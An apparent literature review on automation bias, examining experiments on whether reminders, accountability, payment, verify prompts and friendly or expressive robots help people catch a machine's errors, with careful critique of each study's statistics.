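As the AI improves, the recruiter investigates fewer candidates, and her accuracy falls before it rises. Whether raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 85% helps depends on how burdensome she finds effort (C). When C is 0.1, the upgrade lowers her accuracy from 99.0% to 98.4%, because she stops doing useful checks that took little effort. When C is 0.3, it raises her accuracy from 91.0% to 92.9%, because she was already skipping many checks and now has better advice to fall back on. The model assumes that effort always reveals the truth, which is far from the case in recruitment.

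Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 freelance recruiters with at least a year's experience. They earned about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each read 44 CVs and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics for a software job. The CVs described real people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter no AI or one that was right almost always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time. He told those with an AI how accurate it was. After 12 practice CVs with feedback, the recruiters judged the other 32 without feedback. The analysis left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

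| Help | Average time per CV | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20.2 seconds | 72.3% |
| 75% AI | About 30 seconds | About 75.4% |
| 85% AI | About 19 seconds | About 74.4% |

Recruiters spent significantly longer on each CV with the weaker AI than with the stronger (85%) one, but those with the stronger AI took about as long as recruiters who had no help. These times suggest that mediocre AI makes people work harder than they otherwise would, rather than that good AI sends them to sleep, as the paper's title suggests. The extra time fell from 12.5 seconds per CV in the first 16 CVs to 7.8 seconds in the last 16. Recruiters had to click to open each part of a CV, and the number of clicks did not differ significantly between the groups. As in the circuit-board experiment, counting how much information people uncovered did not reveal a change in how they worked.

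The claim that the weaker AI led to better decisions is much less secure. The one-percentage-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which gave more credit for correct decisions made with confidence, the weaker AI did better, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the analysis. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is too strong for the accuracy figures.

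Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. Recruiters using the 85% AI would have scored about 11 points higher if they had accepted all its advice. In his view they relied on it too little, and the employer should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. His argument is sound for the CVs, where recruiters without help were slightly less accurate than even the weaker AI. It doesn't apply to circuit boards, where people working without marks found about 80% of the defects and could catch most of the ones the robot missed. Encouraging someone to check a machine is useful only if she can recognise its mistakes. Dell'Acqua reports accuracy over all the CVs, not separately for those the AI got wrong, so his results don't show how often recruiters failed to correct it.

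Collins also points out that the recruiters' instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentages. They described the stronger AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some" mistakes. He suspects that the percentages had no effect. If the wording was responsible, a machine that describes its own record favorably could make people less careful without being more accurate.

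### Feeling responsible and paying attention

A partner's appearance can also affect how much people consider the work their own. In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004), 292 students collected parts from drawers for about 20 minutes with a partner that carried the bins and knew where everything was. The partner was a man, a robot with a face and clothes, or the same robot in a metal casing. Written instructions called the partner the student's supervisor, peer or subordinate. A hidden operator steered the robot and spoke for it, using the same script in every condition.

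Students felt more responsible for the task with the machine-like robot (5.02 on a scale of 1 to 7) than with the human-like one (4.64, p = 0.01). They felt most responsible (5.24) when the machine-like robot was their subordinate. The robot's status alone had no significant effect on how responsible they felt, but students blamed a robot supervisor more for mistakes and gave it less credit for success.

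Students did not consistently feel less responsible as their partner became more human. Those who worked with the man rated their responsibility at 4.81, between the ratings for the two robots. Even the robot with a face was not very lifelike, and people in a pilot study rated its human likeness at 3.69 out of 7. A robot that praised people and remembered their names might have a larger effect, or a different one.

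Hinds and colleagues built five problems into the task, such as a missing part, and recorded whether students consulted their partner about them. Reliance scores did not differ significantly between the human-like robot (4.60 out of 5) and the machine-like one (4.42). How responsible students felt was almost unrelated to how much they relied on their partner (a correlation of −0.06). Asking the partner was sensible because it had better information about these problems, so the experiment measured useful reliance and can't show whether a human-like robot would lead people to accept its mistakes.

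More recent work suggests that people keep feeling responsible as long as they have a real choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, analysed the responses of 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone online. In each of ten videos, the drone ran into trouble and participants had seven seconds to choose an action. A simulated AI greyed out any of the six possible actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available. At least one available action was safe in every video except the last, in which every action led to a crash.

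Afterwards, people whom the AI had left with a single action felt less responsible than everyone else. Whether the AI left two, four or six actions made no significant difference. People with a single action could still reject it, but they did so in only 22 of 700 decisions. They also made better decisions than the others, presumably because they had no wrong action to pick. Most participants had probably never overseen drones, and nothing real was at stake, so the result may not hold for trained operators.

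An inspector who can overrule her robot's marks has a real choice on every board. On this evidence, she would probably still feel responsible, as the students in the circuit-board experiment did, but those students still missed twice as many of the robot's mistakes. A message meant to make her feel more responsible could therefore do so without changing her detection rate.

People seem to be poor at noticing that they pay less attention when a machine helps them. In the circuit-board experiment, both groups strongly agreed that they had put a lot of effort into the search and done a very good job. In Skitka's experiment, students with and without the panel gave similar ratings of their effort, and those who said they had tried harder made no fewer errors. These questions asked only for a general impression at the end, and ratings near the top of a scale leave little room for differences.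 Dell'Acqua also asked recruiters whether they had made their maximum effort and felt responsible, but the paper does not report their answers, so it is unknown whether professionals notice the change better than students do.

Encouragement may not help people who don't notice that they are slacking. A reminder to "stay focused" may seem fair to someone who thinks her effort has dropped, but it gives someone who believes she is already working hard no reason to change. Asking people to rate their own performance seems to help when they work alone, but someone who misjudges her own effort might only give a confident wrong answer.

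It is uncertain how large the problem would be in a factory, because most of these participants were students. Those in the circuit-board experiment all had a background in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, so they may have known more than most inspectors about the dangers of relying on automation. Cymek and colleagues add that people are less likely to loaf in a laboratory, where they assume someone is analysing what they do. Both points suggest the problem could be larger at work. However, professional inspectors have more practice at finding defects and may face consequences for missing them, which could make it smaller.

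If the students' results are roughly right, encouragement would have to recover about one in five of the defects that a machine misses to close the gap, and even a useful message may not do that. An experiment would need about 180 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a message that closed half the gap. This assumes that the machine misses five defects per person and that scores vary as much as they did among the students who had the robot's marks. Cymek and colleagues had 20 people working with the robot's marks.

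## Experiments that raise the stakes of checking a machine

An importance reminder such as "These boards go into ventilators" can help only if it makes an inspector care more about mistakes. Several researchers have raised the stakes more directly by telling people they would have to explain their decisions, paying them for correct answers, or describing the harm that a robot's errors would do. Most of these experiments gave people output from a machine that was sometimes wrong, so they can show how extra motivation affects reliance.

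Higher stakes don't always lead to more careful work. Suppose a machine produces 1,000 results, of which 100 are wrong, and a person checks 300 at random. Those 300 include about 30 wrong results, and she notices the error in 80% of them, so she catches about 24. After a warning about the cost of mistakes, she might check 450 results instead. She might still check 300 but choose more doubtful ones, which include 60 wrong results instead of 30. Or she might check no better than before but reject another 150 results to be safe.

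| Response to the warning | Results checked | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 300 | 24 | 0 |
| More checking | 450 | 36 | 0 |
| Better-aimed checking | 300 | 48 | 0 |
| More rejection | 300 | 39 | 135 |

The last column shows why indiscriminate suspicion doesn't work better than 50% more checking, although it would seem slightly better to a researcher who counted only the wrong results she rejected.

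### Having to explain one's decisions

Accountability means being ready to explain one's actions to someone else. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) distinguishes it from responsibility, which is an obligation. An inspector may feel responsible for every board without expecting anyone to ask why she passed one. The difference could matter, because students in the circuit-board experiment missed more defects with the robot's marks than without them, even though they felt just as responsible.

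In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested participants from two populations in a simulated cockpit. Those who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) similarly found that people made fewer omission and commission errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

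The effect of accountability probably depends on what people are accountable for. Someone who expects to justify her accuracy has a reason to compare the machine's advice with other evidence. But if an inspector's manager asks only how many boards she finished, she is accountable for speed and has a reason to accept the advice without checking it.

Making professional pilots more accountable, by contrast, had no significant effect on their performance in *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998). The pilots, who flew highly automated aircraft, completed simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed to report an event or gave misleading information. The researchers then looked for other differences and found that pilots who reported an internalised sense of accountability were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors.

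This second finding is a correlation, because the researchers could not assign pilots an internalised sense of accountability. Conscientious pilots might both feel accountable and check their instruments, without one causing the other. Pilots who had checked carefully might also have been more inclined to describe themselves as accountable. The researchers found the pattern only in a later analysis, after the experiment's planned comparison showed no effect.

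Mosier and colleagues found that when pilots explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. If pilots can't reliably recall what was on their instruments, their accounts of how they worked may be unreliable too.

Imposed accountability may have failed because pilots are already accountable for their passengers' lives, and a researcher's questions after a simulated flight add little to that. A reminder could likewise add little for an experienced inspector who has heard about ventilators many times. Students lack that experience, so experiments on them may overestimate how much a reminder could affect professionals.

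The audience may also matter. Wilkins describes research by Philip Tetlock in which people expected to justify their opinions to someone who disagreed with them. Some thought about the issue in more complex ways, but others shifted their views. A 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability usually worked best when people learned about it before making a decision and did not know who the audience was. An inspector who had to explain herself to the robot would know exactly what it had concluded from its marks on the board, and agreeing with them would be the easiest way to avoid an argument.

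Wilkins points out that in earlier studies of accountability and automation, a researcher stayed in the room as an authority figure. Wilkins wanted to know whether accountability would still work without one. Forty people played a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards about their decisions, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data.

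The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared with the automated partner, in their own scores, and in the partner's scores. They did not differ significantly in their combined scores, their ratings of workload, or their ratings of how prepared they were to justify their decisions. The three significant differences may reflect only one effect, since sharing resources affects both players' scores. Being recorded could also explain the result, because the comparison group believed that no data would exist. The game tested how people cooperate with a machine, so it can't show whether the prospect of an interview helps them catch its mistakes.

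### Telling people to verify

A prompt to verify is closer to what a robot might say during a shift. Skitka's second flight experiment compared students flying alone and in pairs. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the warning panel, and the other half saw only the instruction.

The experiment also varied what the students were told beforehand. One group was told that they could verify the panel's instructions against the gauges and map, and another that they had to. A third group also had to verify every instruction, and was taught that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

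The word "Verify" made no significant difference to either kind of error. None of the training reduced omission errors, but it did affect how often crews followed the panel's six wrong instructions:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| Students could verify | 3.84 |
| Students must verify | 3.31 |
| Students learned about the errors and must verify | 2.59 |

Teaching people about the errors seems to have worked better than ordering them to check, but the evidence is weaker than Skitka's report suggests. The report gives a test statistic (F) of 12.80 for the effect of training, but with 32 crews in each group, its averages and standard deviations imply a value of about 3.8. Although the overall effect would still be statistically significant at that value, the difference between the crews who learned about the errors and the crews who only had to verify could easily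 be chance.

Even the best-trained crews followed 43% of the wrong instructions, although they knew the gauges and map were always right. Their training was also more than encouragement, because it combined a warning with specific information about how people make mistakes.

The "Verify" prompt had little chance of reducing omission errors because it appeared only with the panel's instructions, and the panel gave none when it missed an event. A robot that asked the inspector to double-check each red mark would have the same weakness, since it would not prompt a check of the unmarked boards, where its missed defects are.

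The prompt also appeared beside both correct and incorrect instructions. After seeing it dozens of times beside correct ones, students had little reason to take it as a sign of an error. A prompt that depended on what the person was doing, like some reminders in cars, would at least not appear every time.

Designers can instead force people to think before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait for the machine's explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment with such methods. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also fewer of its correct ones, which looks at least partly like the last row of the opening table, in which people reject more of everything. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which suggests that an inspector's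 opinion of a robot's prompts would be a poor guide to whether the prompts work.

### Describing what a robot's mistakes would cost

*The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance* (Talone, 2019) describes the experiment closest to an importance reminder. In virtual reality, people guarded the perimeter of an area while a robot teammate searched it for target objects. The robot was 90% reliable in some environments and 10% reliable in others, so people needed to rely on its decisions in the first and not in the second.

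Talone divided participants into four groups. Some learned that the consequences would be serious if the robot missed a target, and others learned that they would be minor. Under each condition, some received minimal information about the robot's reliability, while others received complete information, including what made it more or less reliable.

In this experiment, people with complete information knew when the robot was likely to be wrong, and they relied on it more when it performed well and less when it performed poorly. Describing the consequences of the robot's mistakes did not affect how appropriately people relied on it.

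The large changes in reliability may have left little room for the stakes to affect checking. By the checking rule introduced earlier, a check is worth nine times as much when the robot is wrong 90% of the time as when it is wrong 10% of the time, and few warnings could raise the perceived harm of a mistake ninefold. An inspector's robot is more likely to be about equally reliable on every board. If she is close to the point where checking no longer seems worthwhile, a modest increase in the stakes could still change whether she checks.

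A score for appropriate reliance can also stay the same when people's behaviour changes. Suppose people accept 80% of the robot's decisions in an environment where it performs well and 40% in one where it performs poorly. If the right response is always to accept the first kind and reject the second, they respond appropriately 70% of the time, averaged across the two environments. If a warning then makes them more suspicious in both, so that they accept 65% and 25%, they reject more bad decisions but also more good ones, and their average is still 70%. To rule this out, researchers have to look at the two environments separately.

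Skitka also found no effect of stakes in an experiment without a simulator. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft with one damaged engine. The computer indicated damage to one engine and the gauges indicated damage to the other, and the students had to choose which to shut down. Skitka varied the stated reliability of both sources and whether the nearest airport was close or far, since shutting down the wrong engine would be more dangerous far from an airport.

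Students generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the airport had no overall effect on their choices. This was sensible, because greater danger is a reason to look for more evidence but doesn't make the less reliable source a better guide. The students couldn't look for more evidence, so the experiment didn't test the behaviour that higher stakes would be most likely to change.

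It does help explain the commission errors in the flight simulator. When students could see both sources and knew how reliable each one was, they showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably followed the panel's instructions without checking the gauges, rather than reading the gauges and dismissing them. If so, a message that got people to look could well prevent these errors. The earlier finding that people sometimes look at a display without taking it in makes this less certain.

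### Paying people for correct answers

Money had a clearer effect in an experiment with mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 114 people to find which of four exits led out of a large maze, with a suggestion from a simulated AI. Each participant earned a bonus of one cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, in random order. Half of the participants saw only the AI's suggested exit. The others also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze, and this route passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

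The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted. It was lower when a correct answer was worth 50 cents than when it was worth one cent, with an estimated difference of 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46). If this estimate is in log-odds, the usual scale for a choice between accepting and rejecting, someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions at one cent would accept about 28% at 50 cents.

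Highlighting the route made mistakes easier to see and had a larger effect than raising the bonus fiftyfold. The effect was 2.47 on the same scale, which would reduce a rate of 50% to about 8%. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions.

These results support the idea that people weigh the benefit of checking against the effort it takes. They are weaker evidence of how much a higher bonus improves on ordinary motivation. Everyone in the bonus experiment worked for both amounts, so people may have tried harder for 50 cents or stopped bothering when a correct answer was worth one cent. A comparison with a group working on the same mazes at the same time without a bonus could have shown which explanation was right.

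If some people did take less care when only one cent was at stake, reminding people that a task is important could have an unwelcome side effect. If a robot gave reminders only for boards going into hospital equipment, the inspector might check boards for toasters less carefully. That could be a good use of limited attention, but only if the robot's maker had intended it.

Each participant also saw only a few wrong suggestions, and overreliance does not measure how people treated correct ones. The overreliance result alone therefore doesn't show that participants did better without becoming suspicious of every suggestion. They could plausibly have done so, because anyone who traces the route can find the right exit.

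A much larger experiment found no benefit from payment. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the AI's answers. Participants judged whether the figure given for each of ten tables was correct. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. The researchers measured performance on the remaining seven, four of which were wrong.

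Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right one. Separately, half of all participants learned just before starting that the most accurate 10% of participants would receive an extra £0.75.

| Change to the task | Wrong figures accepted | Correct figures rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People had to enter the right figure | More | Fewer | 68%, compared with 66% without this step |
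| The first three figures were wrong, not right | No meaningful change | Slightly more, possibly by chance | No meaningful change |
| A bonus for the top 10% | No meaningful change | Slightly more, but too few to matter | No meaningful change |

Beck and colleagues emphasise that people accepted more wrong figures when rejecting one meant extra work. But the extra work also made them less likely to reject correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. It was slightly higher in a simple comparison (p = 0.028) and unchanged in an analysis that accounted for other differences between participants. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject any figure, but no worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

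Reminding an inspector that the task is important could instead make her more willing to reject boards. If she has to fill in a form for every board she rejects, shortening the form might have a similar but longer-lasting effect.

A comparison with the maze experiment helps explain why the bonus failed. A participant in the top-10% scheme could expect to gain 7.5 pence on average, compared with a basic payment of £1.95. Someone who thought she had no chance of reaching the top 10% had no financial reason to try harder. In the maze experiment, every correct answer earned the bonus, and someone who solved eight mazes at the higher rate would earn $4, as much as the standard payment for taking part.

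Extra effort would also have achieved less with the emissions tables, because some errors required participants to understand the rules for reporting emissions, and a bonus could not make up for not knowing them. Participants caught only 31% of these errors, compared with 82% of the figures with a changed digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. Beck and colleagues also suspect that many participants were already doing their best, and some had sent messages saying how motivated they were.

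Inspecting circuit boards probably falls somewhere between these tasks. Motivation could help people find the kind of defects that students overlooked when they had the robot's marks, but not faults they wouldn't recognise even when looking straight at them.

### When suspicion helps

Participants' attitudes towards AI predicted their performance better than any of the three changes to the task. Among those in Beck and colleagues' study who had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier, the more sceptical accepted fewer wrong figures and rejected more correct ones, but were more accurate overall. *Bias in the Loop* (*Harvard Data Science Review*, 2026) concludes that success depends on who reviews an AI's output and how organisations structure the review, as well as on the AI.

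The researchers did not change anyone's attitude, so they can't show that making people more sceptical would make them more accurate. The sceptics' advantage may also depend on the AI's high error rate, which was 57% across the seven tables that counted.

The advantage could reverse with a better machine. As an invented example, suppose a sceptic catches 70% of wrong figures but rejects 25% of correct ones, while a more trusting person catches 60% and rejects 20%.

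| Share of the AI's figures that are wrong | Sceptic's accuracy | Trusting person's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 72% | 69% |
| 5% | 75% | 79% |

When only 5% of the figures are wrong, the sceptic still catches more of the errors, but she also rejects far more correct figures because there are more of them to reject. A test with a very unreliable robot would therefore make a reminder that raises an inspector's suspicion look better than it would be on a production line. Whether the added suspicion is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and a hospital might prefer the sceptic.

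Stress may also change reliance, and a vivid reminder of what could go wrong might be stressful. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf tested stress and payment together. Before the main task, they stressed some participants with the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people perform in front of evaluators. They motivated some with money. Participants then learned patterns with advice from two AI partners, one highly reliable and one not, which alternated every ten rounds.

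Payment and stress both affected whether people relied on the better partner, and payment had the stronger effect. Both had little effect on decisions about the worse partner. Changing decisions about the worse partner would have been more useful for helping people catch a machine's mistakes, because that partner made more of them. However, people may already have been ignoring it, which would have left little to change.

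Participants took longer to reject advice than to accept it, especially from the better partner. Decisions were slowest when people were both stressed and motivated by money. McGuire and Bernkopf suggest that people thought more deliberately when they went against a reliable adviser. But people also hesitate when they feel torn, which need not improve their decisions. Beck and colleagues found that people who spent longer on the task accepted fewer wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones. A robot that made an inspector slower and more anxious might therefore make her seem more careful without improving her decisions.

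### When the machine does the reminding

In most of these experiments, the researchers set the stakes. They could question participants, record their mistakes or pay them, and participants had reason to believe they would. A robot that tells an inspector her work is important usually can't do any of these things. Its message changes what she stands to lose only if someone with authority over her acts on it.

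The word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment is the clearest example of a message from the machine's own display, and it had no measurable effect. Training from a person was more successful, but it also contained far more information, so the experiment doesn't show whether people are more effective than machines at encouraging checking. A fair comparison would require showing the same explanation on the display or having an experimenter say only "verify".

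A machine might also weaken the sense of accountability it is supposed to strengthen. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warns that computer systems can diminish people's sense of moral agency and responsibility and so erode accountability. An inspector who hears her robot talk about patients' safety may feel that someone is already looking after the patients. To keep trust from affecting their results, Vasconcelos and colleagues always called their system "the AI", gave it no human characteristics and described its answers as suggestions. The effect of their bonus was therefore measured with an impersonal machine, and a sociable robot could weaken or strengthen it.

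The robot could try relying on a person's authority. Telling the inspector "Your supervisor will go over ten of these boards with you this afternoon" gives her a specific reason to be careful, and it matters little who tells her as long as she believes it. If the supervisor never appears, she will soon stop believing it. This message is closer to a warning about consequences than to encouragement, and a factory could get much the same result by putting the review on her schedule.

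## Experiments on friendly or praising machines and reliance

An inspector who has worked beside a kind robot for a year might say that she depends on it. She could mean that she accepts its marks without checking them, that she would hate to work with any other machine, or that she can't concentrate unless it keeps encouraging her. We can learn little about the others from an experiment that measures only one of these.

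### Three meanings of dependence

Accepting wrong output is overreliance, which shows up only when the machine makes mistakes that people could catch.

Wanting to use a machine again is a preference, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. This preference can do harm indirectly. If inspectors persuade a factory to keep a charming robot that misses 10% of defects instead of a curt one that misses 5%, they will have twice as many missed defects to find, however carefully they check.

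Performing worse once encouragement stops is harder to identify, because losing a benefit is different from becoming dependent on it. These invented detection rates show the difference:

| Encouragement | Defects found in first half of shift | Defects found in second half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 60% |
| Throughout the shift | 78% | 70% |
| First half only, and the benefit ends with it | 78% | 60% |
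| First half only, and the inspector has come to depend on it | 78% | 50% |

Suppose a robot encourages an inspector during the first half of a task and then stops. If the benefit ends with the encouragement, her performance returns to the level of someone the robot never encouraged. A drop below that level could mean she has come to depend on encouragement, but she may also have tired herself by working harder in the first half. In that case, a rest would restore her performance without more encouragement.

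### A team-building talk before the task

*The Trust Project* (Rivers, Lohani and colleagues, 2016), a report by Yale University researchers for the US Air Force, describes an experiment with a robot that was friendly before the work began. Sixty-six people met a robot avatar in a virtual environment. Some of them, chosen at random, had a social and emotional conversation with it that was meant to build a team. The others had an equally long conversation that contained only information, as one with an ordinary decision aid might.

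The participants then imagined that they had made an emergency landing on the moon. They ranked ten items, such as rope and an inflatable raft, by their importance for getting back to Earth. The robot presented its own ranking and discussed the differences with them before they submitted a final version. The second task followed a similar procedure, but the participants used simulated satellite pictures, emails and phone conversations to identify someone who might be planning a bombing.

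Rivers and colleagues measured reliance by how far people moved their rankings towards the robot's. They asked about trust after the task. Their analysis fitted an equation of this form:

reliance = a + b × trust + c × talk + d × trust × talk

Here talk is 1 after the team-building conversation and 0 after the informational one. The coefficient b measures how closely reliance followed trust after the informational conversation, and b + d measures this after the team-building one. If trust is measured as the difference from its average, c is the difference in reliance between two people with average trust who had different conversations.

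After the informational conversation, trust did not predict reliance (standardized slope 0.004, p = 0.99). After the team-building conversation, people who trusted the robot more also relied on it more. Each additional standard deviation of trust went with a move 0.60 standard deviations further towards the robot's ranking (p = 0.01).

This doesn't mean that friendliness increased reliance. The table shows what the slopes would predict if average reliance were the same in both groups.

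| Trust in the robot | Reliance after informational talk | Reliance after team-building talk |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | Average | 0.60 below average |
| Average | Average | Average |
| One standard deviation above average | Average | 0.60 above average |

In this case, the friendly conversation would have made trusting people rely on the robot more and distrustful people rely on it less, with no overall change. The report gives no value for c and does not compare the groups' average reliance or average trust, so friendliness could have raised reliance, lowered it or left it unchanged. The researchers list the closer link between trust and reliance among the benefits of presenting the robot as a teammate, but they do not list higher reliance.

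Even the closer link is uncertain. The difference between the two slopes had a p-value of 0.06 and a rough 95% confidence interval of about zero to 1.2. This analysis included only about 40 of the 66 participants, and the report does not explain why the rest are missing. The direction of cause is also unclear because people rated their trust after they had finished. Someone who had just accepted several of the robot's suggestions might have called it trustworthy to make sense of her choices.

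Changes in rankings also can't show overreliance. Suppose a participant ranks the rope first. The program automatically places her first item fourth in the robot's list, and after the discussion she moves the rope to third. Moving it two places towards the robot's answer gives her the same reliance score whether she has learned something from the robot, because the rope belongs fourth, or accepted bad advice, because it belongs first.

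The robot derived its list from each person's own choices, so it was right or wrong only by accident. It gave poor advice to people who began with an excellent ranking and possibly better advice to those who began with a poor one. Scoring the first and final rankings against an expert's would have shown which changes were improvements. Even then, the robot's rule made it disagree with everyone about equally, unlike a machine that is usually right and occasionally misses something.

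Friendliness might increase reliance by strengthening people's belief that physiological sensors help the robot connect with them and support them. Participants who held this belief more strongly relied on the robot more in both tasks (slopes of 0.41 and 0.35). The team-building group held it somewhat more strongly than the other group, though again with a p-value of 0.06. An inspector who thinks her robot can sense that she is tired might similarly assume that it will make up for her lapses. But the researchers did not vary the belief separately, so a general tendency to trust machines might explain both the belief and the reliance.

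The clearest benefit of the team-building conversation was that people felt more able to cope with the task's stress, with average ratings of 4.20 compared with 3.76 (p = 0.035). This could matter in vigilance work, which people often find stressful. The ratings don't show that people performed better, and a short conversation beforehand may not have the same effect as praise or reminders during a shift.

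### When a likeable robot makes mistakes

People may follow a friendly robot more readily while it seems competent and then turn against it when it fails. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied the reaction to failure using Pepper, a humanoid robot. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory, where a hidden operator made Pepper follow a script. Pepper made eye contact, nodded and gestured with half of the men, but stayed motionless with the others while following the same script.

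Each participant had three interactions with the robot Pepper. The first was four minutes of casual conversation about subjects such as travel or music. The participant then imagined being stranded on an island and chose the most useful of three items, after which Pepper argued for one of the others. The participant also ranked five paintings by preference, heard Pepper's criticism, and could revise his ranking.

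The robot Pepper behaved well in the first two interactions. In the third, it made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons, interrupted people and asked them to repeat themselves. The researchers measured its influence by how often people changed a decision to match its suggestion. That influence fell by more than half, and trust also fell. People had good cause to follow Pepper less, since its reasons no longer made sense.

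Accounts of the study differ on how much expressiveness affected the loss of trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* says that trust fell faster and more dramatically with the expressive robot. The researchers' Fortune article (2026) similarly says that people are more suspicious of a robot that makes errors, especially an expressive one. According to Drexel University, trust dropped sharply for both versions, but the drop affected people's decisions only when the robot was expressive.

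In both the Drexel and Air Force experiments, people's trust was more closely connected to their behaviour when the robot was sociable. After a friendly conversation, people with more trust relied on the avatar more. When the expressive Pepper misbehaved, people with less trust followed it less. A sociable manner may therefore lead people to act on their feelings about a machine, whether good or bad. This would help an inspector if her trust reflected how often the robot missed defects, but harm her if it reflected how much she enjoyed talking to it.

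Two small experiments can't establish this, though, and the Pepper result comes from exploratory analyses. These linked activity in the prefrontal cortex to higher levels of the hormone oxytocin, higher oxytocin to lower trust, and lower trust to less influence, but only with the expressive robot. Topoglu and colleagues suggest that oxytocin, which people often associate with bonding, here made people more sensitive to the robot's bad behaviour. They call this a "vigilance response", meaning wariness of a social partner rather than the sustained attention an inspector needs to find rare defects.

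The errors also came in the third interaction, when participants had already spent a long time with the robot and may have been bored with the tasks or less interested in pleasing it, so some of the decline might have happened without any errors. Topoglu and colleagues report that further analyses with a counterbalanced order weakly supported the pattern involving oxytocin. The experiment also included only men.

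For inspection work, the type of error may matter more than any of this. A person notices when a robot interrupts him, but an inspector may not notice when a robot fails to mark a cracked capacitor. If she overlooks the crack too, her trust won't fall. A warm manner might make her follow the robot for months and then distrust it too much after one embarrassing failure. To test the first half of that prediction, researchers would need to compare how often people accept wrong suggestions from expressive and motionless robots before noticing any errors. The Pepper experiment can't provide that comparison, because the robot made no deliberate errors in its first two interactions and people's favourite paintings have no correct order.

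Politeness does little to make up for a robot's mistakes when people can see them. Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors*, had 59 young adults with engineering backgrounds use a mobile robot and a robot arm in two tasks. The polite versions greeted people, offered choices and avoided imposing on them. The strict versions did none of this, but were not rude. People rated the polite robots that made no errors most favourably, and rated the strict robots that made no errors above the polite ones that did.

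An earlier experiment with a humanoid robot called BERT2 seems to show the opposite. Digital Trends' *Would you lie to a robot to avoid hurting its feelings?* describes how the robot passed people eggs, oil and salt for an omelette. One version worked without communicating, while another made many mistakes but apologised profusely and changed its facial expression. Most people said they would rather employ the expressive robot as a kitchen assistant, even though it was less efficient. Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016), by the researcher who ran the experiment, adds that a robot's expressiveness could lead people to trust it more despite its mistakes.

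The difference may be due to BERT2 apologising for its mistakes, whereas the robots Kumar and colleagues studied were polite throughout. However, the evidence on apologies is also mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite one experiment in which people responded better when a robot politely acknowledged a malfunction, and another in which people preferred a robot that ignored its errors. Participants in the two studies may also have wanted different things, since engineers assessing a machine may care most about accuracy, while people making an omelette may not mind a delay.

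Both experiments measured what people thought of the robots, and the BERT2 experiment also measured whether they would employ the robot. Neither set of answers shows that people accepted wrong output, because someone can want to keep a clumsy robot and still notice its mistakes.

One finding suggests how affection could discourage people from correcting a machine. At least one participant in the omelette experiment was willing to lie to BERT2 to avoid hurting its feelings. Kumar and colleagues also cite research in which people behaved politely towards a computer that had been polite to them. If an inspector felt this way, she might hesitate to delete a red mark while the robot seemed to be watching, even if she was sure the board was sound. She would then make a commission error out of politeness rather than because she believed the robot was right. To test this, researchers would need to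 show two groups the same wrong marks and let one group delete them openly and the other without the robot appearing to know.

### Support during the task

*The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* (Sebo, Dong and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which Jibo, a tabletop robot 28 centimetres tall, gave encouragement during a survival exercise. The analysis covered 117 teenagers in groups of three. Two members of each group first worked together with a robot while the third worked with another robot in a separate room. The third member then joined the pair, and the group had 30 minutes to select and rank eight useful items from a list of 25.

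Jibo answered questions about the items and the environment in every group. In 29 of the 39 groups, it also made supportive remarks such as "good idea Salim" or simply "yeah". These groups heard about 50 such remarks in half an hour. The robot made them after a fixed proportion of people's comments, regardless of whether the ideas were good.

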